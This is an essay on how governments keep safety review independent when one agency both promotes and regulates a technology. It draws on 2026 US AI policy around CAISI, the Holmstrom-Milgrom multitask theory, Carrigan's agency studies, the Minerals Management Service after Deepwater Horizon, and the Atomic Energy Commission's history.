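# Keeping safety review independent when agencies that promote AI also govern it

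## Promotion missions, safety missions and the ways governments combine them

Governments promote technologies and also try to find out which ones are dangerous. In a safety review, officials examine a drug, a reactor or a computer system, and someone in government then allows, restricts or forbids it. The review is independent to the extent that people who want the technology to spread cannot dictate, delay or suppress the result.

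In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreigners off two models it had just released. Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it had no way to check users' nationalities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the order resulted from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the findings of the government's own testers seem to have mattered little. But S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

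The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by November 2026 the government had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Two missions in one government

A promotion mission is a legal or political duty to help an industry or technology grow, sell, export or outcompete rivals. A safety mission is a duty to find out whether a product or activity is dangerous, and to limit it if so. Nuclear power has the clearest legal rule for keeping the two apart. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, governments drew up the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the treaty took effect in October 1996. Article 8 requires each member state to ensure "effective separation"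 between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (text in IFRC 2020). Because the wording refers to functions, a country could probably keep both in one ministry as long as they stayed effectively separate.

A body that must both promote AI and review its safety has a dual mandate. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has one on a small scale. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks, which include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

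An agency has a dual mandate when its duties include both promotion and safety. A safety reviewer is subordinate when people with a promotion mission can overrule, delay or hide its findings, or cut its funding. A regulator whose only duty is safety is still subordinate if a ministry of industry writes its budget, while a safety division inside a promotional agency could in principle be well protected from interference. How reliably dual mandates produce subordination is an empirical question.

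Governments have good reason to want both promotion and safety. New technologies bring medicines, tax revenue, exports and military strength, and a country that forbids every uncertain technology gives these up. Promoters also have a reason to want safety, since an industry may lose public consent altogether after one bad accident.

Putting both missions in one agency also has practical advantages. People who understand a new technology are scarce, and they mostly work for whoever is building or funding it. Companies also tend to share more with an office they regard as friendly, which matters when testing depends on voluntary agreements, as it does at CAISI. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy appeals partly because it has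 national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but that agreement means it also does business with the firms whose models CAISI would be testing.

### Where the missions collide

Promotion and safety missions are usually compatible. A guideline on securing a computer system, for example, helps both the firm that sells the system and the people who rely on it. But in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Andrew Reddie, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, sees a growing tension between two visions of AI governance, one that manages risk by controlling access and one that favors innovation, diffusion and competition (Reddie, 2026). Such a tension can stay abstract for years, until an official has to make a decision.

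Promotion and safety conflict most plainly over release dates. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, may submit to pre-deployment evaluation, testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Each extra week of testing loses the developer sales and perhaps its lead, but testers can nearly always use another week. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, which meant that someone had to decide how long the delay should last.

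Licensing makes one official responsible for weighing promotion against safety, because the product cannot lawfully ship until that official signs. The choice of procedure can also determine which departments have a say. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for US export licences. The June restriction, however, was issued as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. At the hearing S&P Global covered, Kessler said that such letters do not need those departments' approval.

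A small budget limits safety review less visibly than rejecting its findings does, because it leaves reviewers unable to make some findings at all. According to Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a loan. When House members tried in June to authorise closer to $100 million, a procedural rule held the figure to $20 million, so no one had to argue publicly for less testing.

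Buyers, journalists, legislators and rival firms can act on a finding once it is published. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described a pause while the administration carried out a new presidential order on AI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) made a largely promotional case for publishing: more research from CAISI "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem". The promotion and safety missions can therefore both favour publication. The administration did not obviously agree. By September it had still not released the framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White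 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Four arrangements

Governments have found roughly four ways of fitting the missions together.

- One agency holds both. Until Congress split it in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted civilian nuclear power and also licensed the reactors.
- Two offices sit under one department, known as the host department. The US Commerce Department contains CAISI, which tests AI models for danger, and the International Trade Administration, which helps American firms sell abroad.
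- Several agencies decide or advise together on an interagency board. US export licensing works on this pattern when Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all review an application. An agency that loses the argument may have a right of escalation, meaning that it can take the case to a higher level.
- A separate regulator has the safety mission to itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and leaves the promotion of nuclear power to the Department of Energy.

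Agencies do not always fit neatly into promotion or safety roles. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for useful comparisons with AI. They scored agencies on measures such as staff expertise and the use of risk assessment. The highest scorers included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but also the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines from inside a health department, and the federal office that licenses commercial space launches, which has a statutory duty to promote the launch industry too. The researchers treated a high score as a reason to study an agency, not as an endorsement.

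### Some American terms

Much of the well-documented experience is American, so a few American terms need explaining. A department is what most countries call a ministry. The president appoints its head, the secretary, with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the secretary at will, meaning at any time and without giving a reason. A statute is a law that Congress has passed. Congress also approves government funding.

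An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments. It needs no vote, and a later president can cancel it with another order, but it cannot grant powers or money that Congress has withheld. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme under which AI developers can give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. CAISI's duties do not rest on a statute either, as Transformer notes, so they are easy to rearrange.

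An independent commission is a regulator outside any department, led by several members with fixed terms. For most of the last century, many such members also had removal protection, meaning the president could dismiss them only for stated causes. At the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, five commissioners served seven-year terms and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six to three that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to remove the people who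 wield it.

On the same day as the ruling, the Court kept removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026), the law firm Paul, Weiss expects further litigation over which other agencies perform a core executive function. The Court also did not reject the idea that the ruling need not apply to a body with no executive power. A safety regulator that can block a product plainly exercises executive power, so the president can probably now remove its leaders at will. A body that only investigates and advises has a better claim to protected terms, although the justices did not decide that.

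### The five controls

Nobody can read subordination off an organisation chart. A rough test is to ask who holds each of five controls:

1. Who can say no?
2. Who can overrule that no?
3. Who appoints and removes the reviewer?
4. Who sets the budget?
5. Who may publish?

Other lists are possible, but researchers who study regulation focus on much the same things. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, includes clear roles, protection from undue influence and the structure of the deciding body among its principles for regulators. *Being an Independent Regulator* lists finance, leadership, staff behaviour and the political cycle as the entry points for undue influence. The nuclear convention requires states to give the regulator adequate authority, money and staff.

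A hypothetical case shows why the first control is not enough. Suppose a Ministry of Industry contains a Battery Safety Office, whose director must approve every home battery before it goes on sale. The director formally has a veto, but the minister can reverse any refusal within ten days, appoints the director and can dismiss the director at will. The ministry's finance division funds two testers to handle forty applications a year, and only the ministry's press office can release test reports.

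Suppose a large manufacturer wants its new battery on sale before winter, but three of the two hundred units tested overheat. The director of the safety office refuses to approve it, the minister reverses the decision, and the test report is not published. The following year a similar battery comes in, and the director, wanting to keep the job, approves it with a warning label. The minister has no more decisions to reverse after that. An outsider who checks the record five years later sees that the director has a veto and that the minister has overruled it only once, and might well conclude that the office is independent.

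Suppose that only the fifth control changed, so that the director could publish test results without permission. The minister could still reverse a refusal, but would have to do so while newspapers were reporting how many batteries had overheated. The minister could also still sack the director, so the controls need to be read together.

A reviewer can make a difference without veto power. The UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer found that in the safety documents for their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities and credited CAISI, its US counterpart, with none. The UK institute has several times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff.

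Distance from political leaders is not always an advantage. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could be right, because the arrangement might strengthen control over the budget while weakening control over publication.

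Someone has to be able to overrule a regulator, and in the US executive branch that authority ultimately rests with the president, who is always responsible for both promotion and safety. By a strict reading of the test, safety review is therefore subordinate to some degree nearly everywhere. It is more useful to compare how high a decision must go before someone can reverse it, and whether that person must do so openly and give reasons.

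### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can err by releasing a dangerous product, which does harm *H*, or by blocking a safe one, which forfeits benefit *B*. If the reviewer puts the chance that a product is dangerous at *p*, releasing it does an average harm of *pH*, and blocking it forfeits an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the better choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be nineteen times the benefit, the reviewer should block any product with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous.

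An agency that cares only about promotion acts as if *H* were close to zero and approves nearly everything, while one that cares only about safety acts as if *B* were zero and refuses even when *p* is tiny. Public blame pushes reviewers toward refusing, because a bad drug's victims are identifiable and their families can sue, while a patient who dies waiting for a good drug may never have heard of it. Counting only the disasters would always make the strictest regulator look best, so a fair comparison of structures has to count both harmful approvals and mistaken refusals.

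Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a government was wrong to approve a model or wrong to restrict it. A person close to Anthropic, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said that the government had tested Fable 5, one of the two models in the June dispute, and approved its release. Three days after the launch, the government restricted it, citing the risk of diversion. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* treats the restriction as the mistake because the same bypass of the safeguards worked on rival public models that the government did not restrict. Officials would presumably reply that the risk is no smaller because other products share it.

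The formula also separates two kinds of interference. An elected minister has a good claim to decide how much harm a country will accept for how much benefit, even against the advice of the safety staff, because that is a political judgement. But a minister who cuts the testing budget, replaces the testers or withholds their results interferes with the estimate of *p*, and so changes what the government knows about the danger. The minister's decision can then be too lenient or too strict without anyone being able to show it.

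## How one agency with two missions comes to neglect one of them

A safety mission can lose ground even when no minister interferes with it. Staff have limited time and tend to spend it on work their superiors notice. Promotion usually produces results that superiors can count, such as licences issued, leases sold or revenue collected. Success in safety mostly means that accidents don't happen, and nobody gets much credit for that.

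### Effort follows the score

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants two kinds of work from one employee but can measure only one of them. The employee earns a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. If an hour of either task is equally tiring, the employee can earn more without extra effort by moving hours from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Any bonus, however small, therefore leads the employee to spend all their hours on the measured task.

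The employer's best response is to weaken the bonus. Say that an hour of measured work is worth *B₁* to the employer and an hour of unmeasured work is worth *B₂*, and that each extra hour of measured work crowds out *k* hours of the other kind. For an employee who does not mind risk, the best bonus per hour is

*a* = *B₁* − *kB₂*

The more the unmeasured task matters, the less the employer should pay for the measured one. Once *kB₂* is as large as *B₁*, the employer should pay a flat salary, even if it has a good measure of output.

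Suppose a safety reviewer works 40 hours a week. An hour spent on approvals adds 1 to the office's score and is worth 1 to the public. An hour spent searching for hazards is worth 2 to the public but adds nothing to the score. The office needs at least 20 hours of approvals a week to keep up with applications, so the best week for the public has 20 hours of each. That week is worth 20 + 40 = 60 to the public and scores 20. A reviewer who spends all 40 hours on approvals scores 40, which is twice as high, but the work is worth only 40 to the public, which is a third less. Because the hours are fixed, *k* is 1, and the formula gives 1 − 2 = −1, so no positive bonus for approvals is worth paying.

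Conscience helps up to a point. A reviewer who would give up $10 rather than skip an hour of hazard search will ignore a bonus of $9 an hour for approvals and give in to one of $11. Real reviewers tire of doing one thing all week, so they would shift toward approvals gradually rather than all at once. Rewarding the hazard search too is difficult because a count of hazards reported encourages trivial reports, and a count of hours rewards time spent whether or not the reviewer searches carefully. Speed is much easier to measure, so a review deadline can act like the bonus in the example.

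Holmstrom and Milgrom also argued that an employer often does better by giving the measurable tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. In the example, one half-time reviewer could earn bonuses for approvals while another searched for hazards on a flat salary, and the public would get its 60. This is the best theoretical argument for splitting an agency, but it assumes that whoever is in charge wants both tasks done and just can't measure one of them. If Congress or the president mostly wants approvals, better measurement will not help much.

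### Giving the neglected goal to another agency

Agencies rarely pay large bonuses, but they and their staff compete for budgets, praise and promotions. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applied the economists' reasoning to government. He argued that agencies will systematically do worse on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because the people who reward agencies learn too little about the hard-to-measure goals to reward success on them. Agencies may still do well on a hard-to-measure goal that conflicts with no other.

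Biber was especially interested in agencies that manage public land. At the end of each year, the US Forest Service can count the timber it sold, but it may need decades to learn whether a forest is still good habitat, and each sale may make the habitat a little worse.

One remedy is to split the goals between agencies, but this is awkward for a forest because the same trees supply the timber and the habitat. Another is to leave the decision where it is and assign the neglected goal to an outside agency, which comments on the decision or lobbies for a different one. The outside agency's staff have no timber quota to meet, so they can concentrate on the habitat, but the deciding agency can ignore them. Congress could instead give the outside agency a veto, but that agency would have a single mission and no reason to care about the timber.

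DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, studied how much agencies can achieve by commenting on another agency's decisions. They looked at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams and had long treated power generation as its real job. In 1986 Congress told the commission to give fish, wildlife and other environmental concerns equal consideration, and required it to adopt the wildlife agencies' recommendations or explain why not. DeShazo and Freeman found that the commission's licences became more protective of the environment afterwards. The wildlife agencies had been free to write letters before 1986, so the duty to answer them probably accounts for much of the change. It is hard to be sure, because the same law also changed the commission's own instructions.

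Splitting missions among agencies also harms the missions that nobody thought to assign. Lee (2019), a law professor, argues that an agency that sticks to its core mission learns to pay selective attention. If Congress instead gives each new problem to another agency as it arises, that also places significant burdens on government and society.

### Do regulators with two missions perform worse?

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from case studies, often of agencies that became famous for a disaster. In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a Harvard dissertation that grew into a 2017 book of the same name, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies. The White House budget office had graded nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, and Carrigan used the part of each grade that covered results, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each agency's score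 was the average for its programmes, weighted by spending, with 1,062 programmes included in total.

| Type of agency | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The regulators with another job scored about 9 points below the other agencies as a group. The gap was about 9.5 points, or a fifth of their average score, when Carrigan allowed for funding and each agency's political leaning, and it was just as large among agencies within the same department.

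This fits the view that dual mandates do harm, but it does not fit the neglect explanation very well. These agencies scored about the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on the rest (48.2), whereas simply moving effort from one mission to the other should have left them doing badly at regulation and well at everything else. Confusion about goals explains part of their gap with other agencies. In staff surveys, 29% of their employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32% elsewhere, but allowing for this shrank the gap by only 14%. Carrigan suspects that the rest has to do with coordination, since an agency that separates its missions to avoid confusion makes it harder for its staff to work together.

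The comparison has weaknesses. President George W. Bush's officials awarded the scores, and agencies with a more conservative reputation did better, with a gap of about 11 points between the Labor Department and the Interior Department. Carrigan controlled for that, but could not follow agencies over time to see what happened when one gained or lost a mission. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. "Something else" covered everything from research to grants, so the study did not directly compare regulators that promote an industry with regulators that do not.

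A more basic problem is that the budget office graded agencies on their stated goals. Ignoring a hazard that no goal covered would not have lowered an agency's grade, so the scores could easily miss the kind of neglect Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict.

In a follow-up, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. However, in Carrigan's mathematical model of whether to split such agencies, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), one agency with conflicting missions can still outperform two if the work behind the missions needs close coordination.

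### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of about 1,600 people in the US Interior Department, sold leases for offshore oil and gas drilling, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven people died, according to NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

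Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the agency's missions conflicted and that the department would divide them. By October 2011, the department had split them among three bodies: the Office of Natural Resources Revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

Carrigan's history of the agency suggests that the usual explanation of the disaster, that an agency earning money from drilling could not bring itself to restrict it, is too simple. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases, while the Geological Survey supervised them and collected the royalties. The Survey neglected royalty collection, even though money is about as measurable as a goal can be, and its failures cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. Its scientists' training and professional interests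 seem to have mattered more than how easily the goal could be measured. The split between the two agencies also caused turf disputes, duplicated work and backlogs of applications. The Interior Department created MMS to fix both problems.

It did so by keeping the revenue staff away from everyone else. They were mostly accountants in Colorado, while most of the engineers and scientists worked in Louisiana. In 2008 government auditors complained that the offshore staff were not passing on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed. Inspectors on the rigs therefore seem unlikely to have gone easy on companies to help colleagues they barely spoke to.

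Critics also pointed out that from the 1990s Congress let the agency keep some of the rent from its leases. But this rent came from leases that were not yet producing, so the agency would have kept more of it by refusing permits to drill. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

Carrigan's argument from audit reports is weaker. From 1986 to 2009 the auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue collection and only 7 mainly about its offshore work. Carrigan reasons that if the agency had sacrificed safety for revenue, it should at least have been good at collecting revenue. But the auditors would also have written few critical reports on safety if safety lapses were hard to see. Native American landowners complained when the revenue office failed to pay them, and some camped outside a government office in protest. The risk of a blowout was harder to notice because it had no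 such victims until a blowout happened.

Those complaints affected budgets. In years when the House oversight committee called the agency in over revenue problems, the revenue office's budget grew by about $9 million a year more than the offshore division's. The offshore division's budget fell by 38% between 1983 and 1997, and the safety programme within it lost 24%. Carrigan reads this as a sign that the two sides competed for money rather than working together to maximise revenue. That seems right, but such competition can also harm safety. A combined agency can underfund its inspectors because a more visible mission is in trouble, even if no one asks them to overlook problems. The division's budget recovered after 1997, when Congress let it spend the rent on its core programmes.

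### Capture or obedience

However, the same division handled leasing and safety, and a single environmental study might support both a lease sale and a safety decision. Carrigan accepts that this arrangement made it possible for production to crowd out safety. After the spill, some of the agency's scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks.

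Many observers blamed capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. Investigators had found employees accepting meals, hunting trips and golf outings from oil companies, and President Obama called the agency's relationship with the companies "scandalously close". But the worst scandals involved the revenue office, which had no say over the safety of wells. The inspectors who took gifts worked in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, where the practice had stopped by 2007. One employee explained that most inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Creating a separate safety bureau would not remove these ties, because it would hire from the same towns.

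Carrigan thinks the agency leaned towards production mainly because elected politicians and the public wanted it to. By the mid-1990s there was broad pressure to produce more oil at home and import less. In 1995, for example, Congress waived royalties on some deepwater leases to encourage drilling. Carrigan traces changes in how the agency regulated largely to presidential directives and statutes of this kind, and finds that Congress reinforced them through its budgets and hearings. The offshore division was winning awards until 2010. Carrigan does not insist that it neglected safety, since oil spills had been at historic lows. But that record is weak reassurance about accidents that are rare and enormous.

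If this is correct, moving safety into its own bureau in 1995 would have changed less than reformers hoped, because the same president and Congress would still have been in charge of it. But the two explanations are hard to separate. Oil companies lobby Congress as well as regulators, and an agency that obeys politicians whom the industry has persuaded will look much like one that the industry has captured.

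The scientists' complaints also matter more than Carrigan suggests. If managers kept risks out of the studies, politicians could not know how much risk they were accepting in return for more oil. A separate safety bureau with the right to publish its findings might at least have told them about those risks.

### Reuniting the bureaus

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would return offshore leasing and safety to a single agency. The stated aims were efficiency and faster permits for offshore drilling (Associated Press, 2026). *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Rep. Huffman's office, 2026) describes a mixture of support, worry and indifference in Congress. On 8 July senior Democrats asked for an investigation of the reorganization (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Two days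 later Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order that created the Marine Minerals Administration.

The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. It justifies merging the leasing and safety bureaus by arguing that having two meant duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and that the safety rules written since 2010 remain in force. It attributes the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to operational failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies" in the old agency. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the merger, points out that an independent commission found that housing leasing and safety together created dangerous conflicts of interest. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators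 of the disaster have also warned that the merger could weaken oversight.

Carrigan's work gives some support to both sides. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan spoke of the need to resist reorganising an agency after a disaster, and Carrigan's dissertation had predicted that the 2011 split would bring back the coordination problems of the 1970s. But the new order guards against the old agency's conflict between revenue and safety, which Carrigan found nearly harmless, and reunites leasing with safety, where Carrigan saw real potential for conflict. The administration also lists "energy dominance" among its reasons for the merger.

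The merger also changes who can overrule a safety decision. The two bureaus already answered to the same assistant secretary, so a dispute between leasing and safety went at least that high if their directors could not agree. Now a single director can settle it inside the agency, and outsiders are less likely to hear of it.

In August the Interior Department proposed, through the new agency, to loosen the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, noted that the Trump administration had first tried this in 2020, before the merger, when leasing and safety were in separate bureaus. Separating them had not stopped a president who wanted more drilling from proposing weaker rules, much as Carrigan would have expected.

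Later that month, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Matt Giacona, the new agency's acting director, was leaving for Halliburton, the oil services company that cemented the Deepwater Horizon well. The move does not show that Giacona favoured the industry in office, and officials also leave single-mission regulators for industry. The order gives the agency's director until April 2027 to settle its internal structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement.

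## Splitting the agency: the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, and the split has lasted more than fifty years, whereas the Interior Department reunited its offshore bureaus less than fifteen years after separating them. The AEC split is also unusually well documented, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, has employed its own historians and let them see the files. One of them, J. Samuel Walker, criticised the AEC on many points, though a historian employed by the NRC may find it easier to criticise its predecessor than the NRC itself.

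### One agency, three jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The president appointed five commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and they decided by majority vote. A general manager ran the staff. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb, so there was no private nuclear industry to promote or regulate.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. Congress told the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy and also to protect the public from radiation. The country was not short of electricity, and *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the rush to develop nuclear power mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win a race to build civilian reactors and that American prestige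 would suffer.

The AEC now made weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its promoters offered utilities free research in government laboratories, subsidies for further research and fuel loans with no charges for seven years. Its regulators reviewed each reactor twice, before granting a construction permit and again before granting an operating licence. The permit required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and a utility could leave some technical questions for later. This suited a technology that was changing quickly, but it meant that the AEC often faced the hard questions after a company had spent its money.

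The AEC had 339 regulatory staff in 1964 and 540 in 1971, out of roughly 7,000 employees (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

### Who held the controls

The regulatory staff could oppose an application, and utilities never took one to its public hearing until they had settled their differences with the staff. But the commissioners, who also had to find customers for reactors, could overrule the staff. Harold Price, who directed the regulatory staff from the beginning, told Congress, "I work for the Commission and I work under their policy guidance." He kept the commissioners' confidence for seventeen years and, by Walker's account, was not inclined to bold initiatives.

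Congress controlled the AEC's budget, in practice through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had eighteen members drawn from both chambers. By the early 1960s this committee authorised everything the AEC spent. Its leaders wanted reactors to be safe, but they often complained that licensing was too slow. An agency that falls out with one congressional committee can usually seek support from another, but the AEC had no other committee to turn to. The Joint Committee also influenced appointments. In 1962 it persuaded a reluctant White House to appoint its staff director, James Ramey, to the Commission.

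The commissioners also decided what to publish, and an early case caused a scandal. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's staff was more optimistic because the utilities had agreed to do more tests. In June, while the staff was still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

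The commissioners approved the permit on 2 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC offered the experts' report to the Joint Committee only in confidence and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, responded with legislation that made the experts' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked this but accepted it because Anderson had attached it to a bill the AEC badly wanted. That bill, which became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, provided $500 million of government insurance against a reactor accident, on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer. Anderson's staff had also considered a separate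 regulator but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

### The separation of 1961

The AEC then tried to deal with the conflict internally. In 1961 the commissioners took Price and the regulatory staff away from the general manager, who also ran the promotional programmes, and had Price report directly to them. In 1962 they set up licensing boards, each with a majority of outside technical experts, to hold the public hearings. They also barred the staff and the companies from discussing a pending case with them in private. In 1963 the regulatory staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters, mostly because headquarters had run out of space.

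These rules made it harder to pressure the staff over a particular reactor, but the same five commissioners still oversaw both promotion and regulation. The separation also helped the promoters. Walker found that other AEC offices saw regulation as a backwater and worried that zealous regulators might interfere with their programmes. It suited those offices if the regulators were isolated, few and overworked.

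The regulators were overworked. Between 1965 and 1970, according to Walker and Wellock, the licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% and the staff by about 50%, which left roughly a fifth as many people per case. The cases were also getting harder. By the late 1960s the AEC was issuing permits for reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the plants with an operating record produced about 200 megawatts or less.

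The separation did not extend to the research budget. The regulators relied on safety experiments run by the AEC's reactor development division, whose main job was to get new reactors built. By 1967 the AEC's experts had concluded that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the core might melt and break through the containment building, the last barrier between the radioactivity and the public. Safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency system that floods the core with water, but engineers had tested such systems very little.

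The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s. The project fell years behind, partly because of weak management and a change of design. The AEC also took money from this and other safety projects to spend on the fast breeder, despite complaints from the regulators. In principle, the regulatory staff could have refused every licence until they had the data, but utilities were queuing up and the commissioners wanted reactors, so the staff relied on cautious engineering judgement instead.

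### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

The regulatory staff could also end up protecting the industry without being told to. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a severe reactor accident in a report called WASH-740, which Congress used when it debated the Price-Anderson insurance. The insurance was due to expire in 1967. In 1964 Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, asked the AEC almost in passing to update the study. Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, led the work, and Brookhaven did the analysis.

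Some people at the AEC expected better results this time because engineers had learned a lot since 1957 and had added more safety equipment, but reactors had also grown. Brookhaven studied a 1,000-megawatt reactor, at least five times the size of the one in the original study, and assumed that its core melted, its safety systems failed and its containment building had a large hole. One estimate was as many as 45,000 deaths, and Brookhaven soon decided to leave casualties out. The radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

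Opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, would use a frightening result against new reactors. But if Brookhaven assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be small, and Congress might wonder why the industry needed government insurance.

The AEC hoped to show that such an accident was at least extremely unlikely. Its contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The firm could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

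A simple calculation gives the same limit. If the chance of a catastrophe in any reactor-year is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, which is 1/500 for 1,500 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with a hundred reactors would average one catastrophe every five years. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe. The contractor's experts believed that the real risk was lower than the limit, and Beck's draft also cited expert guesses as low as one in a billion, but the evidence could not show whether they were right.

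In December 1964 Beck proposed two reports. A short one would say the consequences were worse than in 1957 but not by how much, and a detailed one would follow some months later. In January Beck discussed the drafts with a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, which wanted the AEC to hold back the results.

The commissioners learned of the problem only in March 1965, and most favoured a short letter. John Palfrey, the one commissioner who argued for publication, pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors near cities while still asking for government insurance. That amounted to calling the risk small enough for the public but "not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume".

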